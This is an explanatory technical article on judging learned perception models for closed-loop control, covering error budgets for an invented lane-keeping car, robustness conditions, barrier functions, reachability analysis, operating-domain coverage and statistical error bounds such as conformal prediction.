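# When a learned perception model can be trusted for control: error bounds, coverage of operating conditions and stability across training

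## Perception models inside a control loop

A perception model is a learned component, usually a neural network, that turns raw sensor data into an estimate a controller can use. In a car with automatic lane keeping, the network takes a camera image and estimates how far the car is from the centre of its lane. The controller turns that estimate into a steering command, the car moves, and the camera records a slightly different view. This cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call it a closed loop because the estimates drive the actions and the actions change what the sensors record next. Accuracy alone does not establish that a model is reliable enough to use in such a loop.

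Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, describe the control loop as four functions. The dynamics determine the physical system's next state from its current state and the control command. The sensor turns the state into a noisy observation, such as an image. The perception model turns the observation into an output, and the controller turns that output into the next command. In their example of an emergency brake, the perception model outputs a single bit that indicates whether there is an obstacle. If the model misses the obstacle, the controller does not brake, and the car is closer to the obstacle when the next image is taken.

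In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) study a simulated car that uses two neural networks, YOLO to find the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to find the lane. They point out that without the networks, the car is a classical control system, and engineers have long had methods of proving such systems stable and safe. Those methods would apply to the whole car if the networks came with reasonable error bounds, but they do not, and their errors depend on light and weather in complicated ways. In the simulated rain and fog the errors could grow, and in one scene the detector missed a vehicle altogether.

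### Perception error

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, define the perception error as

e = p(z) − Cx

The letter x stands for the true state of the system, a list of numbers such as the car's sideways position, heading and speed. The raw observation, here the image, is z, and p is the perception model, so p(z) is the model's estimate. C is a fixed matrix that picks out the part of the state that the model has to estimate. If the car is 0.20 m left of the lane centre and the model returns 0.26 m, then Cx is 0.20, p(z) is 0.26, and e is 0.06 m. (Letters vary between papers. Miao and colleagues use e for the environment, meaning fog, rain and light.)

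Written this way, the camera and network together behave like one noisy sensor, which control engineers know how to handle. The best-known method assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution and minimises the average cost. Dean and colleagues reject that assumption for learned perception. In their basic set-up, the error is a function of the state, so the same error recurs whenever the car returns to the same position. They assume only that the error stays below some bound, and they design the controller for the worst sequence of errors the bound allows. Planning for the worst case also suits a car that must never leave its lane.

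Some perception errors cannot be expressed as the difference between an estimated and a true distance. A detector that misses a vehicle, for example, returns no distance at all. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) therefore treats missed detections and measurement noise as separate classes of error. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists missed detections among the hazards that arise without any system fault.

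### A lane-keeping example

An invented example makes the loop simple enough to compute by hand. A car must stay within 0.4 m of the lane centre. Its deviation at step k is x(k), in metres and positive to the left, and there are ten steps a second. From one step to the next,

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where u is the steering correction and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, of at most 0.05 m per step. The controller has no access to the true deviation. It has the model's estimate, y(k) = x(k) + e(k), and it steers back by half of that: u(k) = −0.5·y(k). The state is a single number here, so C is simply 1.

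Putting the three equations together gives

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.5·e(k) + w(k)

So each step halves the car's deviation and adds half of the perception error in the opposite direction. If the model places the car 0.2 m too far left, the controller steers it 0.1 m too far right. The example leaves out heading, tyre slip and the delay between command and movement, and it lets the car move directly sideways, which a real car cannot do.

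### Why average accuracy does not settle the question

Suppose two models each have an average error of 0.01 m over the same 1,000 frames, and there is no disturbance. Model A is off by 0.01 m in every frame. Model B is exact in 980 frames and off by 0.5 m, always to the same side, in the other 20. With model A, the car never strays more than 0.01 m from the centre. With model B, the deviation depends on how the bad frames are spaced. If they are far apart, each one pushes the car 0.25 m off centre and the controller brings it back. If they are consecutive, perhaps because low sun is shining into the camera, the deviation grows to 0.25 m, then 0.375 m, then about 0.44 m, and the car is out of bounds after three steps, or 0.3 seconds. The average error over a fixed test set is the same in all three cases.

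Real lane detectors show a milder version of the same problem. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) tested four of them on 100 one-second clips of road driving, using the steering controller from an open-source driver-assistance system to simulate where the car would have gone. The usual accuracy score is the share of sampled lane-line points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the truth. One detector scored 0.93 and another 0.78, but their largest deviations from the lane centre averaged 0.21 m and 0.20 m respectively, so the large gap in accuracy made no practical difference to the driving. This is partly because the score weights distant points the same as near ones, and the neighbouring lane's far line the same as the line beside the car.

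Accuracy is still informative within a single detector. Sato and Chen took the correlations of about −0.6 that they found between accuracy and deviation within each detector as evidence that accuracy misleads. But lower deviation is better, so a negative correlation means that the car tended to stay closer to the centre where accuracy was higher. Accuracy did not, however, rank the detectors correctly.

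The gap between test scores and driving performance is larger when the test never lets the model's mistakes accumulate. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six end-to-end driving models, which plan a path from images without a separate perception output. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded drives, the four models with a score handled 86–95% of turns under a strict rule. In simulators where each model drove for itself, the six passed 36% of turns on average under a more lenient rule, and the best result was 68%. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

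NAVSIM does not capture this because every situation in it lies on or near a human driver's path, and the model's errors cannot move the car away from that path. Gao and colleagues measured the effect directly for one of the six models. The model planned a path more than a metre from the human driver's in 2–3% of frames when placed at the human's positions inside a junction, and in 12% when driving from positions it had reached by itself. These models are planners, so the percentages do not apply to a lane detector, but a lane detector's errors also move the car to places from which the test set may have no images.

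Fixed tests can still help predict closed-loop driving, but how much depends on what they score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on a fixed benchmark and in closed loop. Average distance from the recorded path had no detectable relation to driving quality, while a score that takes safety into account had a correlation of 0.90 with it, though eight methods is a small sample. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), on models that combine vision and language, found weaker rank correlations, from 0.42 to 0.66 depending on the ability tested. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls such scores proxy evidence, which seems right, and adds that they can disagree with closed-loop results partly because those results also depend on the details of the controller. A safety record therefore applies to a perception model only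 in combination with a particular controller in a particular vehicle.

### Operating conditions and two kinds of coverage

The record also applies only to particular conditions. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The European Commission's 2022 regulation includes in its definition limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The European Commission (2026) has since adapted several of the regulation's definitions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the first global rules for automated driving had been adopted, and these build on the same idea. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, manufacturers must describe the area,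 the roads and their speed limits, the weather and light, and the other road users.

The invented car's ODD might cover driving in motorway lanes with painted lines at 60 to 100 km/h, by day, at dusk or at night, in dry weather, rain or fog. It would exclude snow and roadworks.

ODD coverage, one of two things testers mean by "coverage", is the share of the relevant combinations of operating conditions that the tests have exercised. For example, three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, straight or curved road, and fresh or worn paint make 36 combinations, so tests that reach 27 of them have an ODD coverage of 75%. The word has roughly this sense in the European rules. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the passage that lets authorities analyse the coverage of a manufacturer's tests and set minimum thresholds for it.

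Bound coverage is the share of cases in which the true error lies within the stated error bound. If developers state a bound of 0.1 m and the error stays within it in 9,900 of 10,000 frames, bound coverage is 99%. At ten frames a second, the error still exceeds the bound once every ten seconds on average.

Bound coverage can be high while ODD coverage is low, or the reverse. If all 10,000 frames come from a dry, straight, freshly painted road at noon, bound coverage can be 99% while ODD coverage is 1 in 36, under 3%. Both can also be high when the model is unsafe in some conditions. If the tests include all 36 combinations but only 1% of the frames have fog, a model that exceeds its error bound in every foggy frame and nowhere else has 99% bound coverage and 100% ODD coverage, even though the car is not safe in fog.

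### What a judge of the model has to find out

Assessing a perception model for control means answering several questions in order, because each answer helps interpret the next. The first is how much error the controller can tolerate. For the lane-keeping car, this depends on the 0.4 m limit, the disturbance and the gain, which is the factor by which the loop turns perception error into deviation. Until somebody has worked it out, nobody can say whether an error of 0.1 m is small. The next questions are how large the model's error is and how often it exceeds the stated bound, in which parts of the ODD the testers measured it, and whether training the model again would produce the same figures. The last two are what happens once the model's own estimates steer the car, and what all of this could still have missed because it is too rare to appear in the test set. The draft UN rules set no numerical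 performance limits, as Sidley notes, so manufacturers have to supply the answers and defend them.

The same questions arise wherever a camera or lidar guides a machine. Miao and colleagues cite work that analyzes landing drones, drones flying in formation and vehicles that taxi by camera in this way, and Cleaveland and colleagues cite models of the cameras that guide landing aircraft. An automatic train that watches the track for obstacles has the same kind of control loop, but the limit that matters is stopping distance rather than lane width.

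End-to-end systems are harder to judge this way. A network that maps images straight to a path or a steering command has no p(z) to compare with the true Cx, so there is no perception error to bound or check against a budget. Its behaviour can still be measured, as Gao and colleagues did, but finding out why a turn failed takes more work. They had to intervene from outside the models by moving the car at the entrance to a junction and observing the result. Shifting it sideways by 5 cm made 1 run in 176 fail. Rotating it by 4 degrees toward a model's weak side caused failures in between a fifth and a third of the turns that the model otherwise passed.

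## Working out how much error the controller can tolerate

The error budget is the largest perception error the controller can tolerate while the system stays within its safety limits. It depends on the vehicle, the controller and the disturbances, but not on the perception model, so engineers can calculate it before training the model.

### The budget for the lane-keeping car

The invented car from the previous section must stay within 0.4 m of the lane centre, and its deviation follows

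x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.5·e(k) + w(k)

where e is the perception error and w is a disturbance of at most 0.05 m per step. A perception error shifts the car by half the error's size one step later. The controller halves that shift at every further step, so a quarter of the error remains, then an eighth, and so on. If the error has the same size E and the same direction at every step, these remainders add up:

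0.5·E + 0.25·E + 0.125·E + … = E

The gain from perception error to deviation is therefore 1. Disturbances enter the equation at full size, so their gain is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Gusts of 0.05 m per step can push the car 0.10 m off centre even if the perception model is perfect. That leaves

0.4 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 m

for perception error.

To check this, suppose the car is already 0.4 m off centre, and the error and the gust both push it outward. Its next deviation is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.40 m, so it stays at the limit. With an error of 0.32 m, the next deviation would be 0.41 m.

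The budget also depends on how strongly the controller steers. Here is the same calculation for controllers that correct different shares of the estimated deviation at each step:

| Share of estimated deviation corrected per step | Deviation from disturbances | Gain from perception error | Error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 m | 1 | 0.15 m |
| 0.5 | 0.10 m | 1 | 0.30 m |
| 1.0 | 0.05 m | 1 | 0.35 m |
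| 1.5 | 0.10 m | 3 | 0.10 m |

Gentle steering lets the wind carry the car further. A controller that corrects 1.5 times the estimated deviation overshoots at every step, and errors that alternate in sign can then build up to three times their size. Correcting the full deviation looks best here only because the invented car responds instantly. A real car has a delay between command and movement, so steering that hard could cause oscillation.

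### The shape of the error over time

The original controller has a worst-case gain of 1, which occurs when the error is constant. If the model always estimates the car's position as 0.2 m too far left, the car settles 0.2 m too far right.

Errors that vary from frame to frame partly cancel. Suppose the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The variance V of the deviation then settles where V = 0.25·V + 0.25·σ², so V = σ²/3 and the standard deviation of the car's position is about 0.58·σ. If the error instead alternates between +E and −E, the car swings only E/3 to either side. Alternating errors could therefore reach 0.9 m before using up the 0.30 m left after disturbances. Independent noise has no such firm limit, because several errors in a row can have the same sign by chance.

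The errors of learned perception models often resemble a constant bias more than independent noise. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) contrast the independent sensor noise of control textbooks with the errors of perception modules, which can be strongly biased. Low sun or a badly worn lane line lasts for many frames, and in the invented car a constant error reaches 97% of its full effect after five steps, or half a second. Averaging the estimates over several frames, the usual remedy for noise, does not remove a bias. A camera-based lane keeper should therefore use the gain of 1 unless its developers have evidence that its errors cancel.

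A limit of 0.30 m on every frame is still stricter than necessary for brief errors, since the car recovers from isolated errors of 0.5 m like those of model B in the previous section. But if gusts are already holding the car 0.10 m off centre, two such errors in a row take it out of its permitted range. A budget could allow isolated large errors, but the testers would then have to show that these errors stay isolated.

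### When the error grows away from the training data

A network trained mostly on images from the middle of the lane may be less accurate near the edge. A simple way to describe this is

|e| ≤ R0 + S·|x|

where R0 is the largest error at the lane centre and S is the rate at which the bound grows with distance from it. The car's largest deviation X is then at most 0.10 m from disturbances plus the gain of 1 times the largest error:

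X ≤ 0.10 + R0 + S·X, so X ≤ (0.10 + R0) / (1 − S)

Two models can have the same error at the lane centre, R0 = 0.1 m, but different values of S. If S is 0.4, the deviation stays below 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33 m, and the model passes. If S is 0.7, the bound is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67 m, and the model fails. Tests that use only images from the lane centre would show no difference between the two models.

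The car's deviation can come close to 0.67 m. Suppose the second model underestimates every deviation by 70% and then by another 0.1 m. In a steady gust of 0.05 m per step, the car starts at the centre, crosses the 0.4 m limit after six steps and drifts on towards 0.67 m. Throughout, the controller steers the wrong way or too little because the estimate is too small. At S = 1, the estimate may not change with the car's position, so the deviation has no bound.

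The largest slope this car can tolerate with R0 = 0.1 m is 0.5. At that slope, the error at the edge of the permitted range is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 m, which equals the budget. So the model must meet the budget everywhere the car is allowed to be, including places a competent human driver rarely visits.

### The robustness condition of Dean and colleagues

Dean and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the command and the disturbance. They assume engineers know these weights and learn only the perception model from data. Their proof combines two lemmas.

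The first, "closeness implies generalization", concerns the model. If the perception error changes by at most S per unit of distance within a radius r of the training data, then

E ≤ R0 + S·D

Here E is the largest perception error, R0 the largest error on the training data, and D the largest distance between the system's state and the training data. (How to estimate R0 and S from samples is the subject of the next section.)

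The second, "generalization implies closeness", concerns the controller:

D ≤ N + G·E

N, the nominal deviation, is how far the system would stray from the training data with perfect perception. G is the gain from perception error to state.

Each lemma needs what the other provides. The error stays small if the system stays near the training data, and the system stays near the training data if the error stays small. Substituting one inequality into the other resolves this, provided that S·G is below 1:

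D ≤ (N + G·R0) / (1 − S·G)

The slope bound only holds within the radius r, so D must not exceed r. Rearranging gives the robustness condition:

G ≤ (1 − N/r) / (S + R0/r)

The condition is easier to read as a sum, S·G + G·R0/r + N/r ≤ 1. The terms represent the growth of the error, the error on the training data and the nominal deviation, so a larger value for one leaves less room for the others. For the lane-keeping car, with r = 0.4 m, the model with S = 0.4 meets the condition with a total of 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.90, while the model with S = 0.7 fails with a total of 1.20.

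Dean and colleagues use the condition as a constraint when they compute the controller, so the design accounts for the perception model's weaknesses from the start. For a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints, N grows with the distance between waypoints and with how far the planned route lies from the training data, so a more ambitious route leaves less room for perception error. The controller cannot remove this trade-off, because the dynamics limit how far it can reduce sensitivity to perception errors and improve tracking at the same time.

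#### A missing factor in the error bound

The same two lemmas also give a bound on the perception error itself. Substituting the second into the first gives E ≤ R0 + S·(N + G·E), and therefore

E ≤ (R0 + S·N) / (1 − S·G)

The paper's December 2019 preprint omits the factor S and has N + R0 in the numerator. S belongs there because it converts N, a distance in the state space, into a perception error.

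For the car with S = 0.4, the corrected bound is 0.14/0.6, or 0.23 m, and the printed one is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33 m. The printed bound is safe but loose whenever S is below 1, and too small when S is above 1. For example, with S = 2, G = 0.25 and N = R0 = 0.1, the lemmas give a bound of 0.6, while the printed formula gives 0.4. The robustness condition comes from the bound on D, so this mistake does not affect it.

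#### When the condition is also necessary

Failing a condition of this kind does not normally prove that a system is unsafe. Dean and colleagues show that the condition cannot be relaxed in general for systems whose largest gain over all error sequences equals their gain for a constant error. They prove that for such a system there is an error function with slope S that destabilises the loop once the gain reaches 1/S.

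The lane-keeping car has this property because its gain is largest for a constant error. The destabilising error function is e = −x, whose slope has magnitude 1. A model with that error always estimates that the car is in the lane centre, so the controller never steers.

The result is for the worst error function with a given slope, and a particular model's errors may do much less harm. For example, S is also 0.7 if e = +0.7·x. The model then overestimates every deviation by 70%, so the controller corrects 85% of the true deviation per step instead of 50%, and the car returns to the centre faster. When the slope is steep, it is therefore worth checking the direction of the errors before rejecting the model.

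#### The experiments

Dean and colleagues tested their controllers on generated images of a white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For CARLA they used two perception methods. One was visual odometry, which matched each image against about 200 reference images with known positions. The other was a small convolutional neural network trained on about 30,000 images. They compared controllers designed with the robustness condition against two standard designs without it, over 200 runs.

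The standard controllers drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception and control failed together, while the robust controllers kept it near the data. This was true even for visual odometry, where a failed match between images can make the error jump, violating the assumption of a bounded slope.

The results support the theory's main prediction, that a controller can keep a model in the region where the model works. They are weaker evidence about real driving, because the simulated vehicle moved like a point mass whose two coordinates the controller could push independently, and it followed one fixed reference route. The plots also show the median and quartiles of the tracking error rather than its maximum, which would have been more useful for a worst-case guarantee.

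### Budgets from barrier functions

The linear theory fits lane keeping reasonably well, but many vehicles have nonlinear dynamics or must avoid obstacles. Control barrier functions are a common tool for these cases. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the lane, it could be h(x) = 0.4² − x². The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero as the system approaches the edge. A safety filter enforces this limit by changing the controller's command as little as necessary.

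The filter has to evaluate h at the estimated state, so it intervenes too late if the estimate lies further inside the safe set than the true state. In 2020 Dean and others proposed measurement-robust barrier functions, which add a safety margin to the barrier condition. The margin is proportional to a known bound on the estimation error. Above some error bound, the margin is so large that no command can satisfy the condition, and that bound serves as the error budget. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the approach as suited to static, bounded perception errors, and adapts it for errors that change during use.

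*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a margin that does not require engineers to know the error bound in advance. The paper proves that there are two error thresholds. If the error is below the lower threshold, the system stays in the original safe set. If the error is between the two, the system stays in a larger set whose size depends on the error. For the lane-keeping car, only the lower threshold can serve as the error budget, because the larger set could extend into the next lane.

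For one class of controllers, Nanayakkara and colleagues give this lower threshold as the safety margin divided by the controller's sensitivity, meaning how sharply its command changes when the estimate changes. A larger margin raises the threshold only up to a point, beyond which the controller becomes so sensitive that the threshold falls again. Their guarantee that a suitable margin exists applies only if the commands have no limits, but a real car's steering and brakes do have limits.

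Sun and colleagues start from the perception model instead. They use samples to learn a set of possible true states around each estimate, then train a neural-network controller together with a barrier function that covers this uncertainty. If training fails, their algorithm collects more samples and tries again. If it still fails, it lists the estimates that leave the true state too uncertain, which shows developers where to improve the perception model. The safety of the whole system depends on the learned sets, which contain the true state with high probability but not certainty.

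### Budgets from reachability analysis

Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, assumes worst-case perception errors and computes every starting state from which they can lead to failure. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply it to systems with learned perception in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They hold the controller fixed, so the errors and disturbances are the only inputs to the loop.

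One of Lin and colleagues' examples is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from wing-mounted camera images, and the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. They widened the error bounds step by step to cover more of the errors in a test set, and could prove the aircraft safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of them. At 99.7% the proof failed, and they found a sequence of errors that would take the aircraft off the runway.

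The error budget here is expressed as coverage, the share of test errors that fall within the bound. Raising coverage from 99.68% to 99.7% includes only one more test error in every 5,000, but the system is then no longer judged safe. The guarantee at 99.68% also excludes the remaining 0.32% of errors, and a single one of those may or may not matter. Lin and colleagues found other settings for the controller's two gains that stayed safe at 99.7%, so part of the problem lay in the controller.

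They also compared their analysis with random testing on a simulated rover that navigates between obstacles. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, and still missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision. This is probably because random errors tend to cancel, while the worst errors all push the same way, which is also why independent noise has a lower gain in the lane example.

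The main limitation is the amount of computation required. The taxiing analysis used a grid of about 100 points for each of three variables, roughly a million in all, and took at most two seconds per run. Six variables at the same resolution would need about a trillion points.

### Budgets from statistical error models

All these methods plan for the worst error within a bound. A perception error model instead describes how often different kinds of error occur, without simulating the camera or the network. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* uses such a model for cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The model switches at random between normal detection with a little noise and missed detection. The switching rates determine how often misses begin and how long they last.

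The budget then limits how often errors occur and how long they last, rather than their size in metres, which suits missed detections. The paper derives a condition under which the average squared deviation stays bounded, and a method for designing controllers that meet it. In simulations where detections were missed about 11% of the time, the new controller and three common alternatives all kept the car stable. When detections were missed about 43% of the time and the vehicle ahead kept changing speed, only the new controller kept the car stable. The others lost control of the gap, and the first collision came after about four seconds.

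However, a bound on the mean square is a weak safety guarantee. Suppose the lane-keeping car's root-mean-square deviation is at most 0.1 m. That bound alone would still allow the car to be 0.4 m or more off centre up to 1/16 of the time (about 6%), which would be unacceptable on a motorway. The model also treats the switching rates and noise levels as known and constant, although the paper acknowledges that they can vary with weather, traffic and light. Finally, the model leaves out bias, which in the lane example is the most damaging kind of error for its size.

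### Training against the errors that matter most

An error budget in metres sets the same limit in both directions, but the effects of the errors differ. Suppose the lane-keeping car is 0.3 m left of centre. If the model places it 0.2 m too far left, the controller corrects more than it would with an accurate estimate, and the car ends the step 0.05 m left of centre. If the model places it 0.2 m too far right, the car ends the step 0.25 m left of centre.

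Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, built this difference into training. They computed a risk function, which estimates the future cost of making a given perception error in a given state. They added this risk to the training loss so that the network learned to avoid the more dangerous errors, and they generated more training images for states where an error would make the most difference. They gave little weight to states where a collision was unavoidable, because accurate perception could not help there.

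Corso and colleagues tested the method on a detector that finds other aircraft in camera images, using 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. Compared with ordinary training, the extra training images reduced near collisions by 33%, the modified loss alone helped only slightly, and the two together reduced near collisions by 37%. Most of the benefit came from choosing better data. The researchers state that the method does not guarantee safety, so a model trained this way still needs an error budget and the tests that go with it.

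Rober, Jia and How (2026) have since applied the same principle on the controller's side in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. They train the safety margin of a barrier-function filter in simulated closed-loop runs. The training penalises runs in which the true state becomes unsafe, and it also penalises the filter for changing the controller's command, to prevent excessive caution.

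### Are worst-case budgets too conservative?

Dean and colleagues themselves call robust control "notoriously conservative". The objection is that planning for the worst possible errors makes a vehicle drive slowly or too cautiously, or leads engineers to reject a perception model that would have been safe in practice.

Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot that had to follow a winding path inside a corridor. When the safety margin was large and the actual error was small, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. Rober and colleagues found a similar problem with filters that require a single command to be safe for every state the robot might be in. When an obstacle lies straight ahead and the robot's position is uncertain, steering left is correct for some of the possible states and wrong for others. The robot then hesitates, and sometimes never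 reaches its goal.

But those are drawbacks of particular methods, and better methods have reduced them considerably. Rober and colleagues allow for the worst case only in the part of the calculation that does not depend on the command, which lets the robot commit to one side. They compared filters on a simulated drone with twelve state variables, over 1,000 runs at each error level. At the larger error level they report, an ordinary barrier function led to unsafe outcomes in 17.7% of runs, while neither of their own filters led to any. The average time to the goal was 4.50 seconds with the ordinary function and 4.58 and 4.56 seconds with theirs. They also tested a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted. In ten trials with each filter, the ordinary one allowed three collisions and the learned one allowed none.

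These results depend on the filters having received a correct bound on the error, which for the four-legged robot included the bias the researchers had added. The learned filter, the less cautious of the two, has no formal guarantee.

Miao and colleagues also report that caution reduced performance only slightly in their simulated cruise control. Their method works out which true states could have produced the current estimate, then acts on the riskiest of them. It prevented a safety violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system had failed, and increased average completion time in those 33 by only 2.8%. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the set of possible states, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the true one. If so, the bounds in those cases were too narrow.

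Some of the conservatism in published results also comes from approximations in the calculation. Lin and colleagues compared their reachability analysis with an older, widely used tool that tracks sets of possible states through the network and the dynamics. For the same rover, controller and error bounds, the region that the older tool marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region their analysis marked. Both analyses assumed worst-case errors, so the difference came from the approximations.

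The objection is strongest when developers apply one bound to the whole operational design domain. If the lane model's error reaches 0.35 m in heavy rain and 0.1 m otherwise, developers who use a single worst-case figure have to reject the model for dry roads too. They can avoid this by setting separate bounds for separate conditions or by excluding heavy rain from the domain. A developer could also argue that a lower gain applies because the errors alternate or cancel. That could triple the permitted error in the lane example, but the developer would need data showing that the errors keep cancelling when the sun is low or the paint is worn, the conditions most likely to turn them into a bias.

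## Estimating an error bound from test data

The lane-keeping car can tolerate a perception error of 0.30 m, so its developers need to know how often the model's error exceeds that bound. They can measure this on test images for which they know the car's true position. But a test set is a sample, so the measured share of errors within the bound will differ somewhat from the true bound coverage. Several statistical methods can limit how large that difference is likely to be. They all make assumptions about where the test images came from, and video from a moving car easily violates those assumptions.

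### Counting breaches of a proposed bound

Suppose the developers fix the bound at 0.30 m, run the model on n test images and count the breaches, meaning errors larger than the bound. If the images are independent samples from the conditions the car will meet, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, applies. The probability that the true breach rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

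n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerance and 1 − δ is the confidence. For a tolerance of 0.01 at confidence 0.999, n is 6.91/0.0002, or about 34,500 images. If 0.2% of those images are breaches, the developers can state with 99.9% confidence that the true rate is at most 1.2%. A tolerance of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many images, about 3.5 million. Raising the confidence from 0.999 to 0.999999 only doubles the number.

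Hoeffding's inequality gives the same tolerance whatever the breach rate, which is wasteful when breaches are rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. With 10 breaches in 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true rate to 1.96% at confidence 0.999, while the Clopper-Pearson limit is about 0.24%. (A test with no breaches at all raises its own questions, which come up later under rare failures.)

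Both calculations assume that the developers chose the bound before they saw the results. If they try 100 bounds on the same images and keep the one they like best, they have to divide δ by 100, which raises the number of images that Hoeffding's inequality requires from 34,500 to about 57,600. Both methods also ignore the size of a breach, so an error of 0.31 m counts the same as one of 3 m.

### Why the training data are not enough

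Labelled test images are expensive, and developers already have a large set of labelled training images. However, a model's error on its training images is usually lower than its error on new images, because the training algorithm chose the model to fit the training images. Statistical learning theory corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the range of models the algorithm could have chosen.

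The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, known as EASA, gives one such correction in *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, its preliminary guidance for companies that want to use machine learning in aviation. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the expected error in operation. For n independent training examples, with confidence 1 − δ,

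gap < √( (d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. It can be in the millions for a large neural network. With d and n both at one million, the formula limits the gap only to 0.83, which is useless because an error rate lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the limit to 0.01 with the same d would take about 124 billion training images.

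EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It suggests that applicants can instead derive a bound from a large separate test set, because that bound does not depend on the model's complexity. Deriving it again means counting breaches in the test data.

The agency's objective LM-04 is for applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, and LM-14 is for them to verify those bounds on the test data. If the LM-04 bound came from test images, checking it against the same images would add no evidence, so applicants need new images for LM-14. According to the guidance, a developer who changes the model after poor test results may also have to collect a new test set.

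The same weakness appears in work on control. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a network that returns a set of possible true values for each estimate. It proves that the share of true values outside these sets is at most the training loss plus ε plus a penalty K·√(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters and N the number of independent samples. K is 12 times a ratio that depends on the network and the loss function. If that ratio is 1, a network with 10,000 parameters and a million samples has a penalty of 1.2, so the bound on the miss rate exceeds 100%. A far more informative figure comes from test data, where the learned sets missed the true position of a drone's landing pad in under 0.2% of cases.

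### Conformal prediction

Instead of testing a bound that somebody has proposed, developers can choose the coverage they want and let the data set the bound. Conformal prediction does this with a calibration set, a group of labelled images that played no part in training. Suppose the lane model's errors on nine calibration images, sorted by size and in metres, are

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.21

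For 80% coverage, the developers add one to the number of errors and multiply by 0.8, rounding up any fraction. The result here is 8, so the bound is the eighth smallest error, 0.12 m. If the model then places the car 0.26 m left of centre in a new image, the stated range for the true position is 0.14 to 0.38 m left.

This works because the new image's error is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds for any network and any shape of error distribution. For 90% coverage, the bound would be the ninth error, 0.21 m. For 95%, it would be the tenth, but nine calibration images give only nine errors. Coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration images.

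The argument assumes that the ten errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds when the samples are drawn independently from the same conditions, but not when the calibration images are from summer and the new image is from a snowstorm.

The 80% is an average over operating conditions, so failures in rare fog can again escape notice. Developers can calibrate a separate bound for fog if they have enough foggy images. The 80% is also an average over the calibration sets they might have collected. Nine other images would have given a different bound, and with only nine there is a 7% chance that the bound covers less than 60% of cases. With 999 images and a target of 90%, the coverage almost always lies between 87% and 93%.

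Developers who need a stated confidence can use a higher rank than the standard rule requires. For example, the largest of nine errors covers at least 80% of cases with 87% confidence.

### Conformal bounds inside a control loop

Recent methods use conformal bounds in the controller or in the proof that the closed loop is safe. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the model's output as the true value plus a bounded error, as Dean and colleagues do. It uses conformal prediction to bound that error from data, because strict worst-case bounds may require strong assumptions. It then computes which states the closed loop can reach within a set time. The bounds depend on the state, so the error bound for a lane-keeping system could be narrow near the lane centre and wider near the edge.

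*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies the idea to systems with a finite number of states and actions, using an aircraft on a taxiway as the case study. For each observation, conformal prediction returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A component called a shield then permits only actions allowed in every state in the set. The resulting guarantee applies to one observation at a time. The paper also proves a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, but that proof is for shields with perfect perception.

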